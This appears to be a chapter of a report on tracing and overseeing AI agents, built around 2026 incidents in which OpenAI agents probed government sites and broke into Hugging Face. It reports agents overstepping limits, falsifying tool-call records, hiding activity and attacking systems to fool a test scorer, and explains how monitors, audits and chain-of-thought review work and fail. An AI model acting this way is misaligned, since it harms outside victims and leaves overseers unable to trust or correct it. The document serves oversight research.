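No single clue proves the connection. Anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", and many companies rent servers from Azure. The employees' visits are harder to explain away, but the employees could have been curious readers. Together the clues made a strong case, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed it. The company disputed an outside expert's description of some of the agents' tampering as attempted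 hacking. Asked about OpenAI's silence, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith and that the episode did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because it was unrelated.

The confirmation gave other researchers a reliable sample for comparison. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and stock phrases found on the wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his volunteer group traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI told Reuters he had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. The two counts may overlap, and a shared phrase is weaker evidence than confirmation from the company.

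Some of the best evidence turned up by accident. Vanderbilt University publishes statistics on visits to its website, and Fortune (2026) reports that these showed agents requesting one campus news page tens of thousands of times. Anyone could read the requests, which contained the agents' queries about FBI crime data and one person's access key.

Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, found more agents in the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web link in its own browser and reports what happens. The agents used the service to reach sites they could not otherwise use. The lab's report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes three attempts to break into providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian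 Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents had ordinary research tasks and tried hacking only after other methods had failed. At the university, they were looking for a photograph, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

When an agent goes through a service like this, the site's log normally records the service's address, so the victim's own records point to the wrong party. Transluce could still investigate the attempts because urlquery.net publishes many of its scans. It linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the swarm that OpenAI had confirmed, based on the targets, methods and timing, but did not make that link for the University of New Mexico. It found no sign that any of the attempts had succeeded, but it had only the public scans, and private ones might have recorded something worse.

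OpenAI has confirmed parts of this wider activity. It acknowledged its involvement in Australia and on 25 September disclosed that its models had collected public information from two sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and from the Census Bureau. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the company found no use of SEC credentials and no access to non-public information there. Transluce found similar but cruder traffic from November 2025, though it is less confident that the same agents produced it.

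### Twelve weeks before the email

On 18 June, an OpenAI model opened files on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on prescriptions and on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training the model to do medical research online. Mint reported that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the model had reached both public and non-public files. Officials said that the portal holds no individual medical records and that the underlying Medicare systems were safe.

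OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September, twelve weeks later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had sent an email to a public address, and the email took five more days to reach the government's cyber security staff, according to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. OpenAI later conceded it should have handled its response better. The government has opened an investigation.

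The other victims whose dates are public waited for varying lengths of time:

| Affected outsider | When the agents acted | When OpenAI's role emerged | Delay after the last activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed it | 8 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 10 September, by email from OpenAI | 12 weeks |
| Parse, a start-up whose product agents tried to use | June | 11 September | At least 10 weeks |
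| DseWiki | 24 May to 22 June | Early September, through outside researchers | About 10 weeks |

Evidence can be lost during a delay, since many organisations delete their server logs after a few weeks or months. An agency that keeps logs for 60 days would have had nothing left to check by the time OpenAI's email arrived. It would have had to rely on OpenAI to learn what the model had opened, as well as why.

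The last row of the table also shows that noticing an agent's activity is not enough to trace its source. DseWiki's moderator saw the pages appear and deleted them, but outside researchers had to establish publicly where the pages came from.

### What missing records leave open

In late September, the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security gave itself 48 hours to investigate the OpenAI agents using only public data. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the firm found the agents had taken data from 55 websites between March and 20 September. The sites included those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public, so many of these organisations may have been affected only in that an agent read their statistics in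 an unusual way.

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents' requests to staging sites, where organisations test web pages before publication, including those of the Australian health institute and UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body. Some requests returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. The investigators also examined requests in which agents tried to make a US Department of Education database return more records than it should. Some press reports said the agents had hacked the department, but the investigators verified only the attempt.

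The investigators' most important finding is that nobody can rule out, from public information alone, that the agents reached sensitive data. The agents had opened temporary mailboxes and private accounts on urlquery.net, and some of their methods left records erased or inaccessible.

The missing records also raised the question of whether the agents meant to hide their activity. Asymmetric's co-founder Pippa Thompson said they might have used the tools deliberately "to cover their tracks". But the firm could not distinguish deliberate concealment from a side effect of the restrictions in a test, according to the text of Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, though the headline omits this. An agent that can only read web pages has a practical reason to open an account that lets it do more, and if the account is private, the public can't see the agent's activity,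 whether or not it intended that. The chain of thought might show whether the concealment was deliberate. Zainab Ali Majid, another of the firm's founders, told the Financial Times that OpenAI has the main access to those reasoning records, while the victims hold some records of their own, according to Antena 3.

OpenAI replied that it was "reviewing misaligned model activity" and notifying organisations when it identified potential effects on their systems. It added that most of the activity involved routine research tasks. That may well be true and fits what Asymmetric found, but it gives little information about the exceptions.

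Affected organisations can check records that outside researchers cannot. A hospital, for example, can use its own logs to see whether anyone opened a confidential file. The SEC said that the agents had accessed no private information, and OpenAI's review reached the same conclusion. If the SEC based its statement on its server logs, the two reached that conclusion from different records, which is better evidence than either one's word alone. The CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic did not respond to requests for comment.

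### Agents that identify themselves

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if agents carried reliable identification. The simplest form is an agent identifier, a number sent with every request an agent makes during a given run. The heating firm would find the number in its log and quote it in its complaint, and the association or the creator could use it to find the right transcript among millions. The number should change with each run, because a permanent one would let websites track a tenant's agent across the internet.

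But a number alone is easy to fake, so the website needs to verify who sent it. One way is to check with the supposed sender. In August 2025, Willison found a request in his server's records that was labeled as coming from Bingbot, the program that collects pages for Microsoft's search engine. He entered its network address into Microsoft's checking tool, which confirmed that the address belonged to Bingbot. This method works when an operator sends its traffic from known addresses, but not when thousands of businesses run agents from rented servers.

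Signed web requests solve that problem with a pair of cryptographic keys. The operator keeps one key secret and publishes the other. For each request, the operator's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from details such as the name of the website and the time. The website then checks the signature with the published key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from an old request fails because it has expired.

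The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published a standard for such signatures in 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests by summer 2025. But signing was voluntary, and later that year TollBit was still calling for a requirement that non-human visitors identify themselves.

Signatures would have helped the heating firm more than the victims of 2026. A creator can sign requests that leave through its own gateway, but an agent's requests won't carry that signature if it escapes through a software flaw or has another service open a page for it. A site could block every unsigned visitor, but that would also block its human customers unless their browsers carried some kind of proof.

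A contact duty would cover some of the cases that signatures miss. It would require whoever runs an agent to publish an address where a person answers complaints, and to tell affected outsiders promptly when it discovers that the agent has harmed them. Websites would also have to name someone to contact about security problems, which they can already do through a convention called security.txt, a small file that lists that contact. A message to such a contact might have saved the Australian government five days, but saving the twelve weeks would have required a deadline. Some laws already require companies to report certain incidents to authorities, but those reports may not reach the victim. OpenAI accepted in September that it lacked its own rules for sharing such incidents, and wrote in a post quoted by SecurityWeek, "It's past time for us to define standards."

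With all these measures in place, the heating firm could have traced the booking to the housing association within minutes, quoted the run number and reached someone obliged to reply. The signature would have proved that the association's agent sent the form, but not whether the agent had misread the tenant's message or lied to get the earlier slot.

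## What the creator's logs can establish afterwards

If the heating firm's complaint reaches the creator with a run number, an employee can open the transcript, find where the agent ticked the box in the booking form and read the reasoning just before it. This is the simplest kind of post-hoc audit, and it should take minutes. It works only if the creator's software recorded the whole run, the record still exists when the complaint arrives, and the employee picks the right transcript, reads the relevant part and interprets it correctly.

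All of this was much harder after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research into its offices, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they could and could not learn from its records. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 then joined the attack. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

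### Gaps and false entries in the record

Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off computing environment. Containers sometimes crashed and reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent activity from the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages there and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The researchers estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also broke off early. Altogether, the researchers believe they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

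The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. Those times are needed to establish which agent discovered something first or whether one agent's message prompted another's action. The researchers looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden time, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes.

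But the test favoured stretches with many known times. Elsewhere an estimate could be hours out, and the worst error was about nine hours. At least three agents seem to have tampered with their transcripts before the agent whose method spread across the board did, but the researchers could not rule out errors in the estimated times.

The tampering itself is a more serious problem for an auditor. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents falsified tool calls, so the transcript shows a command or result that differs from the real one. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but sufficiently skilful falsification might be undetectable. Their count is a minimum because the automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the message board.

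In this incident, the agents' reasoning may have been more reliable than their tool calls, even though tool calls seem like the most reliable part of a transcript because ordinary software records them, while the model writes its own reasoning. A search for agents that manipulated their chain of thought to fool the test's scorer found no evidence of it, and agents often wrote openly about their plans to alter the rest of the transcript. The researchers are not sure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them.

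An outside record can show that the creator's log of a tool call is false. The heating firm's server has the booking form as the agent submitted it, and if a box is filled in there but empty in the creator's transcript, the records conflict. Affected outsiders have no copy of the agent's reasoning, so they can't check the creator's log of it this way.

In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts they read. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log. OpenAI may also have meant attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which the researchers never saw succeed either. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

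### Evidence within the agents' reach

Even a complete record can change or disappear in storage. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the message board, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers found attempts to do so, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but they cannot rule it out.

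Repairs can destroy evidence too, because the quickest way to make a compromised system safe is to wipe and rebuild it, which also removes the traces of what happened. Agents had already compromised the software store in late June, and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which erased the messages on an earlier board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old installation's storage, but the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch.

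Cryptographic methods can reveal whether someone has changed a stored record, but they cannot recover actions the software never recorded or correct an entry that was false when it was stored.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and it chose which transcripts the researchers would read. It selected roughly 285 by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of the vulnerabilities used or of Hugging Face's internal systems. It supplied about 80 of these first, then about 200 more.

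The researchers used the message board to test this selection. An agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should show which agent wrote it. The researchers drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They found the agent that wrote the message in only three of those 15 cases, and OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the selected transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

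For the researchers' third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every transcript from the test that contained the name of the board's location. It returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. They sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and linked six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The result is a large improvement on 30 per cent, but the conclusion is slightly overconfident for a sample of 100, because with one message untraced, about 5 per cent of the activity could still have come from elsewhere.

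The larger set changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its report would have left out the falsification, which affects how far anyone can trust the transcripts.

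Tracing messages cannot reveal an agent that never wrote to this board. Some agents passed files through outside services instead, though the researchers believe this was a small part of the communication.

An auditor with no known incident to search for may prefer to read transcripts at random. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 shows misconduct, such as a booking agent lying to get an earlier appointment. Each randomly chosen transcript has a 0.999 chance of being clean, so an auditor who reads 1,000 of them has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of finding no misconduct. The table shows this chance for different sample sizes.

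| Share of transcripts with misconduct | 100 read | 1,000 read | 3,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

If a sample of 1,000 runs contains no misconduct, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000. A creator whose agents complete ten million runs a month could still have up to 30,000 runs with misconduct each month.

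These figures also assume that the auditor recognises misconduct every time and that the sample is random. If the auditor notices only half the cases, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 transcripts rises from 37 to 61 per cent. If the creator picks the transcripts, the auditor can't use the calculation to draw conclusions about the rest.

Small samples were a problem in this investigation, because the researchers looked for deception in only 10 to 30 transcripts on their first visit. If 7 per cent of transcripts contain a falsified tool call, there is a 48 per cent chance that a random sample of 10 will include none of them, and an 11 per cent chance for a sample of 30.

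Random samples are good for estimating how common a behaviour is, and they can turn up problems nobody thought to search for. A targeted search is much better at finding more cases of a known problem. An auditor with enough time would use both.

### Handing the reading to AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 working years.

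The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often directed other agents, searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and picked out passages for the researchers to check. The work used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI also switched off safety filters that interfered with the work and raised the researchers' rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. An outside auditor could hardly have read so much so quickly without the creator's cooperation.

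The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches.

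Some of the AI analysts' errors favoured the agents. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as harmless diagnostics. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, which the researchers had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. They worry that their own account may therefore be too charitable, or may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

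The researchers also could not rule out that the analysts were lying. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analysts, and those agents had readily cooperated with others in activity they described as outside their task. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident that they would have detected any.

Using another company's model would avoid having a model judge copies of itself. But the transcripts would pass through a competitor's servers, and OpenAI hides its reasoning traces to keep competitors from seeing them. An open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face used, would avoid both problems if OpenAI ran it on its own machines, although it might be worse at interpreting the transcripts.

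The researchers believe a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they could not have done a similar investigation without AI in the time they had. They had to choose between an unreliable reading of nearly all the transcripts and a careful reading of very few.

Claims that the researchers checked by hand or confirmed from a second record deserve more trust than counts that rest on the AI analysts alone. For example, a search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. The researchers could correct that figure because they had only ten passages to examine, but nobody could check hundreds of results in the same way.

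The creator has the same problem with its own review. OpenAI says it looked back over the reasoning, actions and outputs in "millions of model rollouts" (individual runs), which is more than any team of people could read.

### What the transcripts explained

Despite these problems, the logs showed how the attack grew, which Hugging Face could not have determined from its own records. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted asking for ideas, and others soon joined in. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. The next morning, an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

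The logs also showed why activity dropped before Hugging Face locked the intruders out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at once. The researchers suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which. To Hugging Face, the drop could have looked like a successful defence or a deliberate retreat.

The most valuable result concerns the models' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and that all the evidence suggested they were narrowly focused on solving the test. The transcripts instead suggest that the models were focused on the test's scorer, and show why it mattered so much to them.

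In each task of the test, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Many tasks were impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the published paper on the test and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they hoped Hugging Face held its code or records of earlier runs.

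OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had worked out. So a false belief about how OpenAI scored the test seems to have driven much of the attack. Hugging Face could not have discovered that belief from its server logs.

The researchers also had an AI analyst label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives are hard to separate because an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer.

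The stronger argument for revising the motive is that the agents already had the answers and had little to gain from stealing them; the labels alone would be weak support. The transcripts justify correcting the earlier account but not rejecting it entirely, because many agents did also look for solutions. OpenAI still wrote in its August report that the agents had tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Two groups with access to the incident's records reached different conclusions about its main cause, and the public can compare their arguments only because both groups published.

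The agents' reasoning also ruled out an innocent misunderstanding. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A third asked the message board for consent to email a dataset's owner and request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or tricking a person into helping. Such ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. A few agents considered telling a human, but none did.

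An agent's stated reason for an action may not be the real cause, so it helps if its behaviour supports the explanation. Many agents wrote that they were cheating because their task was impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. If difficulty had made no difference, the share would have been close to 22 per cent. The agents' explanation therefore fits a pattern that anyone with the logs can check without relying on the agents' reasoning.

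The heating firm would want the same combination of evidence. If the transcript showed the agent reasoning that a false tick would get an earlier slot, and the creator found that the agent ticked such boxes mainly when doing so brought an advantage, the firm would have good grounds to call the tick a lie.

### Questions that a log cannot answer

An audit of this kind comes too late to prevent the harm. The researchers published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face had shut out the last agents. In the boiler case, even an answer the same afternoon would come after the engineer had made a wasted trip and the family without heating had lost its appointment. The audit can still help prevent a repeat, or help someone decide who should pay.

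A log also records only what happened under one set of conditions. The transcripts could not show whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the researchers did not examine this. Finding out would require running the model again under different conditions. The outside researchers could not do this with the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted research access.

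OpenAI ran such an experiment, testing how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. It reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model works with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's commercial products. The results are preliminary and come from the company's own test, but they address the question that a business using such a model would ask, which no transcript from July could have answered.

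The transcript might show that the agent ticked a box falsely in the booking form because its instructions called for the earliest appointment. To find out whether the agent would have answered honestly without that instruction, the creator would have to delete it and run the task many times.

Explaining how training produced the behaviour is even harder. OpenAI searched the records of the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

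Training that rewarded cheating is a plausible cause of what happened in July. But a model will also find more ways to cheat as it becomes more capable during training, so the rise in cheating does not show how much of it resulted from the rewards. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model on corrected versions of the same exercises and see whether it still cheated.

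## Inspecting an agent while it runs

The false tick in the booking form did no harm until the engineer set out for a home where the heating already worked. Anyone who noticed it earlier could have offered the appointment to the family without heating instead. Live inspection is meant to catch such actions before they do harm. People cannot read thousands of runs at once, so creators leave most of the reading to software and call in staff when it finds something suspicious.

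### From a proposed action to a decision

A monitor does this reading. It is usually a second language model with instructions about what to look for. After the agent writes its next tool call, the monitor reads the call and the reasoning behind it, often with the rest of the transcript. It then scores how likely the action is to be harmful or outside the agent's task. The creator decides in advance which scores let an action pass, which block it and which alert a human.

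Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, and the monitor passes everything under 30 and blocks everything over 80. The booking agent writes in its reasoning that it will give a false answer to get an early slot. The monitor scores this at 85 and stops the call before it reaches the heating firm's website. The agent gets a message that it may not enter false information, leaves the box empty and books the next day instead. If the score were 60, the monitor would hold the call until an employee had looked at it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) also mentions replacing the suspicious action with a safer one.

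If the agent had misread "keeps cutting out", nothing in its reasoning would have looked dishonest, and the monitor might well have let the tick pass. The housing association could have caught both the lie and the misreading without seeing the reasoning. Its software carries out the tool calls, so it could hold any form that claims an emergency and ask the tenant whether the heating has failed completely.

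OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also holds some actions until a monitor clears them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this check, Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the agent's sealed-off working area. If the second model considers a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In OpenAI's tests of how its models react to such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5 per cent of runs at the highest reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did.

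A monitor can also run in parallel while the agent keeps working. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system, which the company expanded after the attack on Hugging Face. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

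Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors every use of Astra with tools, including by customers.

### How much an early alarm prevents

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions, and the agents spent about 60 hours inside its systems. Spread evenly over that time, the actions would average about 293 an hour. This is a simplification because some actions came before the agents got in, but the pace is realistic, since the agents averaged 320 an hour on the busiest day. The table shows how much of such an attack a creator would prevent by stopping it at different times.

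| When the attack stops | Actions already carried out | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first action | 0 | 100% |
| After 10 minutes | 49 | 99.7% |
| After 1 hour | 293 | 98% |
| After 24 hours | 7,040 | 60% |
| At a review the following week | 17,600 | None |

OpenAI's procedure allows about an hour for an urgent alarm. If the monitor flagged the first suspicious action immediately, most of the attack would still not have happened by the end of that hour.

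Counting actions can overstate the benefit, because an agent can copy a file of passwords with a single command early on. In July, however, the agents didn't read files on Hugging Face's servers until more than two days after they first exchanged ideas. An alarm within an hour would have come long before the worst of the damage.

A creator mainly needs to hold actions that nobody can undo, and can usually check the rest in parallel. The association can cancel a booking, so an alarm ten minutes later would work almost as well as a block. But nobody can take back an email or recover a deleted file that had no backup. A creator might therefore hold payments, deletions and messages to strangers, and let the agent read web pages with a monitor running in parallel.

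### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stockbrokers had to make similar choices when software began to trade faster than people could follow. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how, on 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges.

Knight had installed new software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. A setting in the new software switched on an old, unused function that was still on that server. The function had originally stopped once it filled a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the counter it relied on and never retested it. While processing 212 customer orders, the function now sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460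 million.

Senior staff saw the positions grow as the market opened. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also had no connection to the software that sent the orders, so it could not stop them. The account that held the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it triggered nothing. Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

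A procedure like OpenAI's, with 30 minutes to raise an alarm and 30 more to check it, would have been too slow for Knight, whose software did all the damage in less than an hour. The SEC found that the firm needed controls just before orders left for the market, such as comparing outgoing orders with those that had come in. Such a control works without information about why the software is placing an order. The housing association could also limit how much its agent spends and how many bookings it makes in a day, without access to the agent's reasoning.

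Fixed limits work well in trading, where a computer can easily check whether an order exceeds them. They would not have stopped the false tick, because it was one booking at a normal price. Detecting it requires something that can compare the meaning of the form with that of the tenant's message.

Before the market opened at 9.30, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that named the error, starting at about 8 a.m. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

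### The costs of constant monitoring

Holding actions for inspection takes time. An automatic check that takes two seconds per tool call adds 40 seconds to a booking with 20 calls, which the tenant would hardly notice. An employee who spent ten minutes on each call would add more than three hours.

Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing being monitored, although this varies widely by type of work. A creator under pressure to cut prices has a reason to monitor less, and its customers would probably not notice if it did.

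Monitoring also reduces privacy. Green and colleagues found that reasoning traces often contain personal data, and a monitor that covers every action processes all of it. The intrusion is greater when an alarm leads an employee to read the conversation, which may include a tenant's account of an illness. If most alarms are false, staff will mostly read the conversations of people who had no part in any misconduct.

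Most alarms will probably be false, even with a very good monitor. Suppose a creator's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor flags 99 per cent of the harmful actions and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real.

If staff need ten minutes to check each alarm, they spend 168 hours a day on alarms, a full shift for 21 people. After a hundred false alarms in a row, staff may also start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

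If a second, slower and more expensive monitor examines the 1,010 alarms, keeps 95 per cent of the real ones and clears 99 per cent of the false ones, staff receive about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones. This is a good reason to build monitoring in several stages, as OpenAI has done. But the calculation assumes that the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful if both run on similar models.

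The creator can also reserve the most severe flags for the worst cases. OpenAI had Astra redo 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation. OpenAI's monitor attached low-level flags to almost 14 per cent of the tasks, far too many for people to examine, and a serious flag to 34. OpenAI also has a higher level for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. Outside artificial tests of the monitor, every flag at that level so far has been false.

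Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when the creator can respond by having the agent try again. Each false alarm then delays the agent by only a few seconds, and nobody has to read anything.

A long attack is also easier to detect than a single bad action. If a monitor recognises a harmful action only 5 per cent of the time, its chance of catching at least one of 100 such actions is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. In practice the chance would be lower, because a monitor that misinterprets one step will often misinterpret the next. But a monitor would have had thousands of chances to catch the agents at Hugging Face, and only one to catch the booking agent.

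### Why a model writes down its intentions

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can only catch what the model writes there. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why a model might write down an intention to misbehave. The task may be too hard to do without written reasoning, or the model may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to.

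Nearly all leading models are built on the transformer, a type of network that passes information up through a fixed stack of layers and then produces a token. Results from the upper layers can return to the bottom only as written text, which the model reads when it produces the next token. Reasoning that takes more steps than the stack can hold therefore has to be written out. The model uses this written chain of thought as working memory, and people can usually understand it because the model learned language from human writing.

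This argument applies best to complicated misconduct, such as a long cyberattack. Korbak and colleagues warn that even then, the model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. A simple act like ticking a box takes almost no reasoning, so a monitor would have to rely on the model's tendency to write down its reasons, which training could easily change.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, the hint appeared in about 25 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. Someone who read only the traces would usually not have learned why the answer changed.

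That is a poor result, but the models could use the hint without extended reasoning, so they didn't need to mention it. Monitorability is a broader measure than faithfulness because it concerns how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect what the model does. A trace can leave out a cause of the model's behavior and still contain enough information to alert a monitor.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures this with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some changed something in the task, as Anthropic had done, and tested whether a monitor could detect the change's influence on the model. Others tested whether a monitor could tell which steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or whether the model had cheated. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that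 reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. But in one test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear, monitorability was very low.

OpenAI's score essentially multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. The monitor in the example above, which catches 99 per cent of real cases and flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, would score 0.989 out of 1, although only one in a hundred of its alarms is real. The score is useful for comparing models, but a creator can't use it alone to predict how many staff it will need to check alarms or what share of those alarms will be real.

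OpenAI also found that a creator can make an agent easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, but it uses more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

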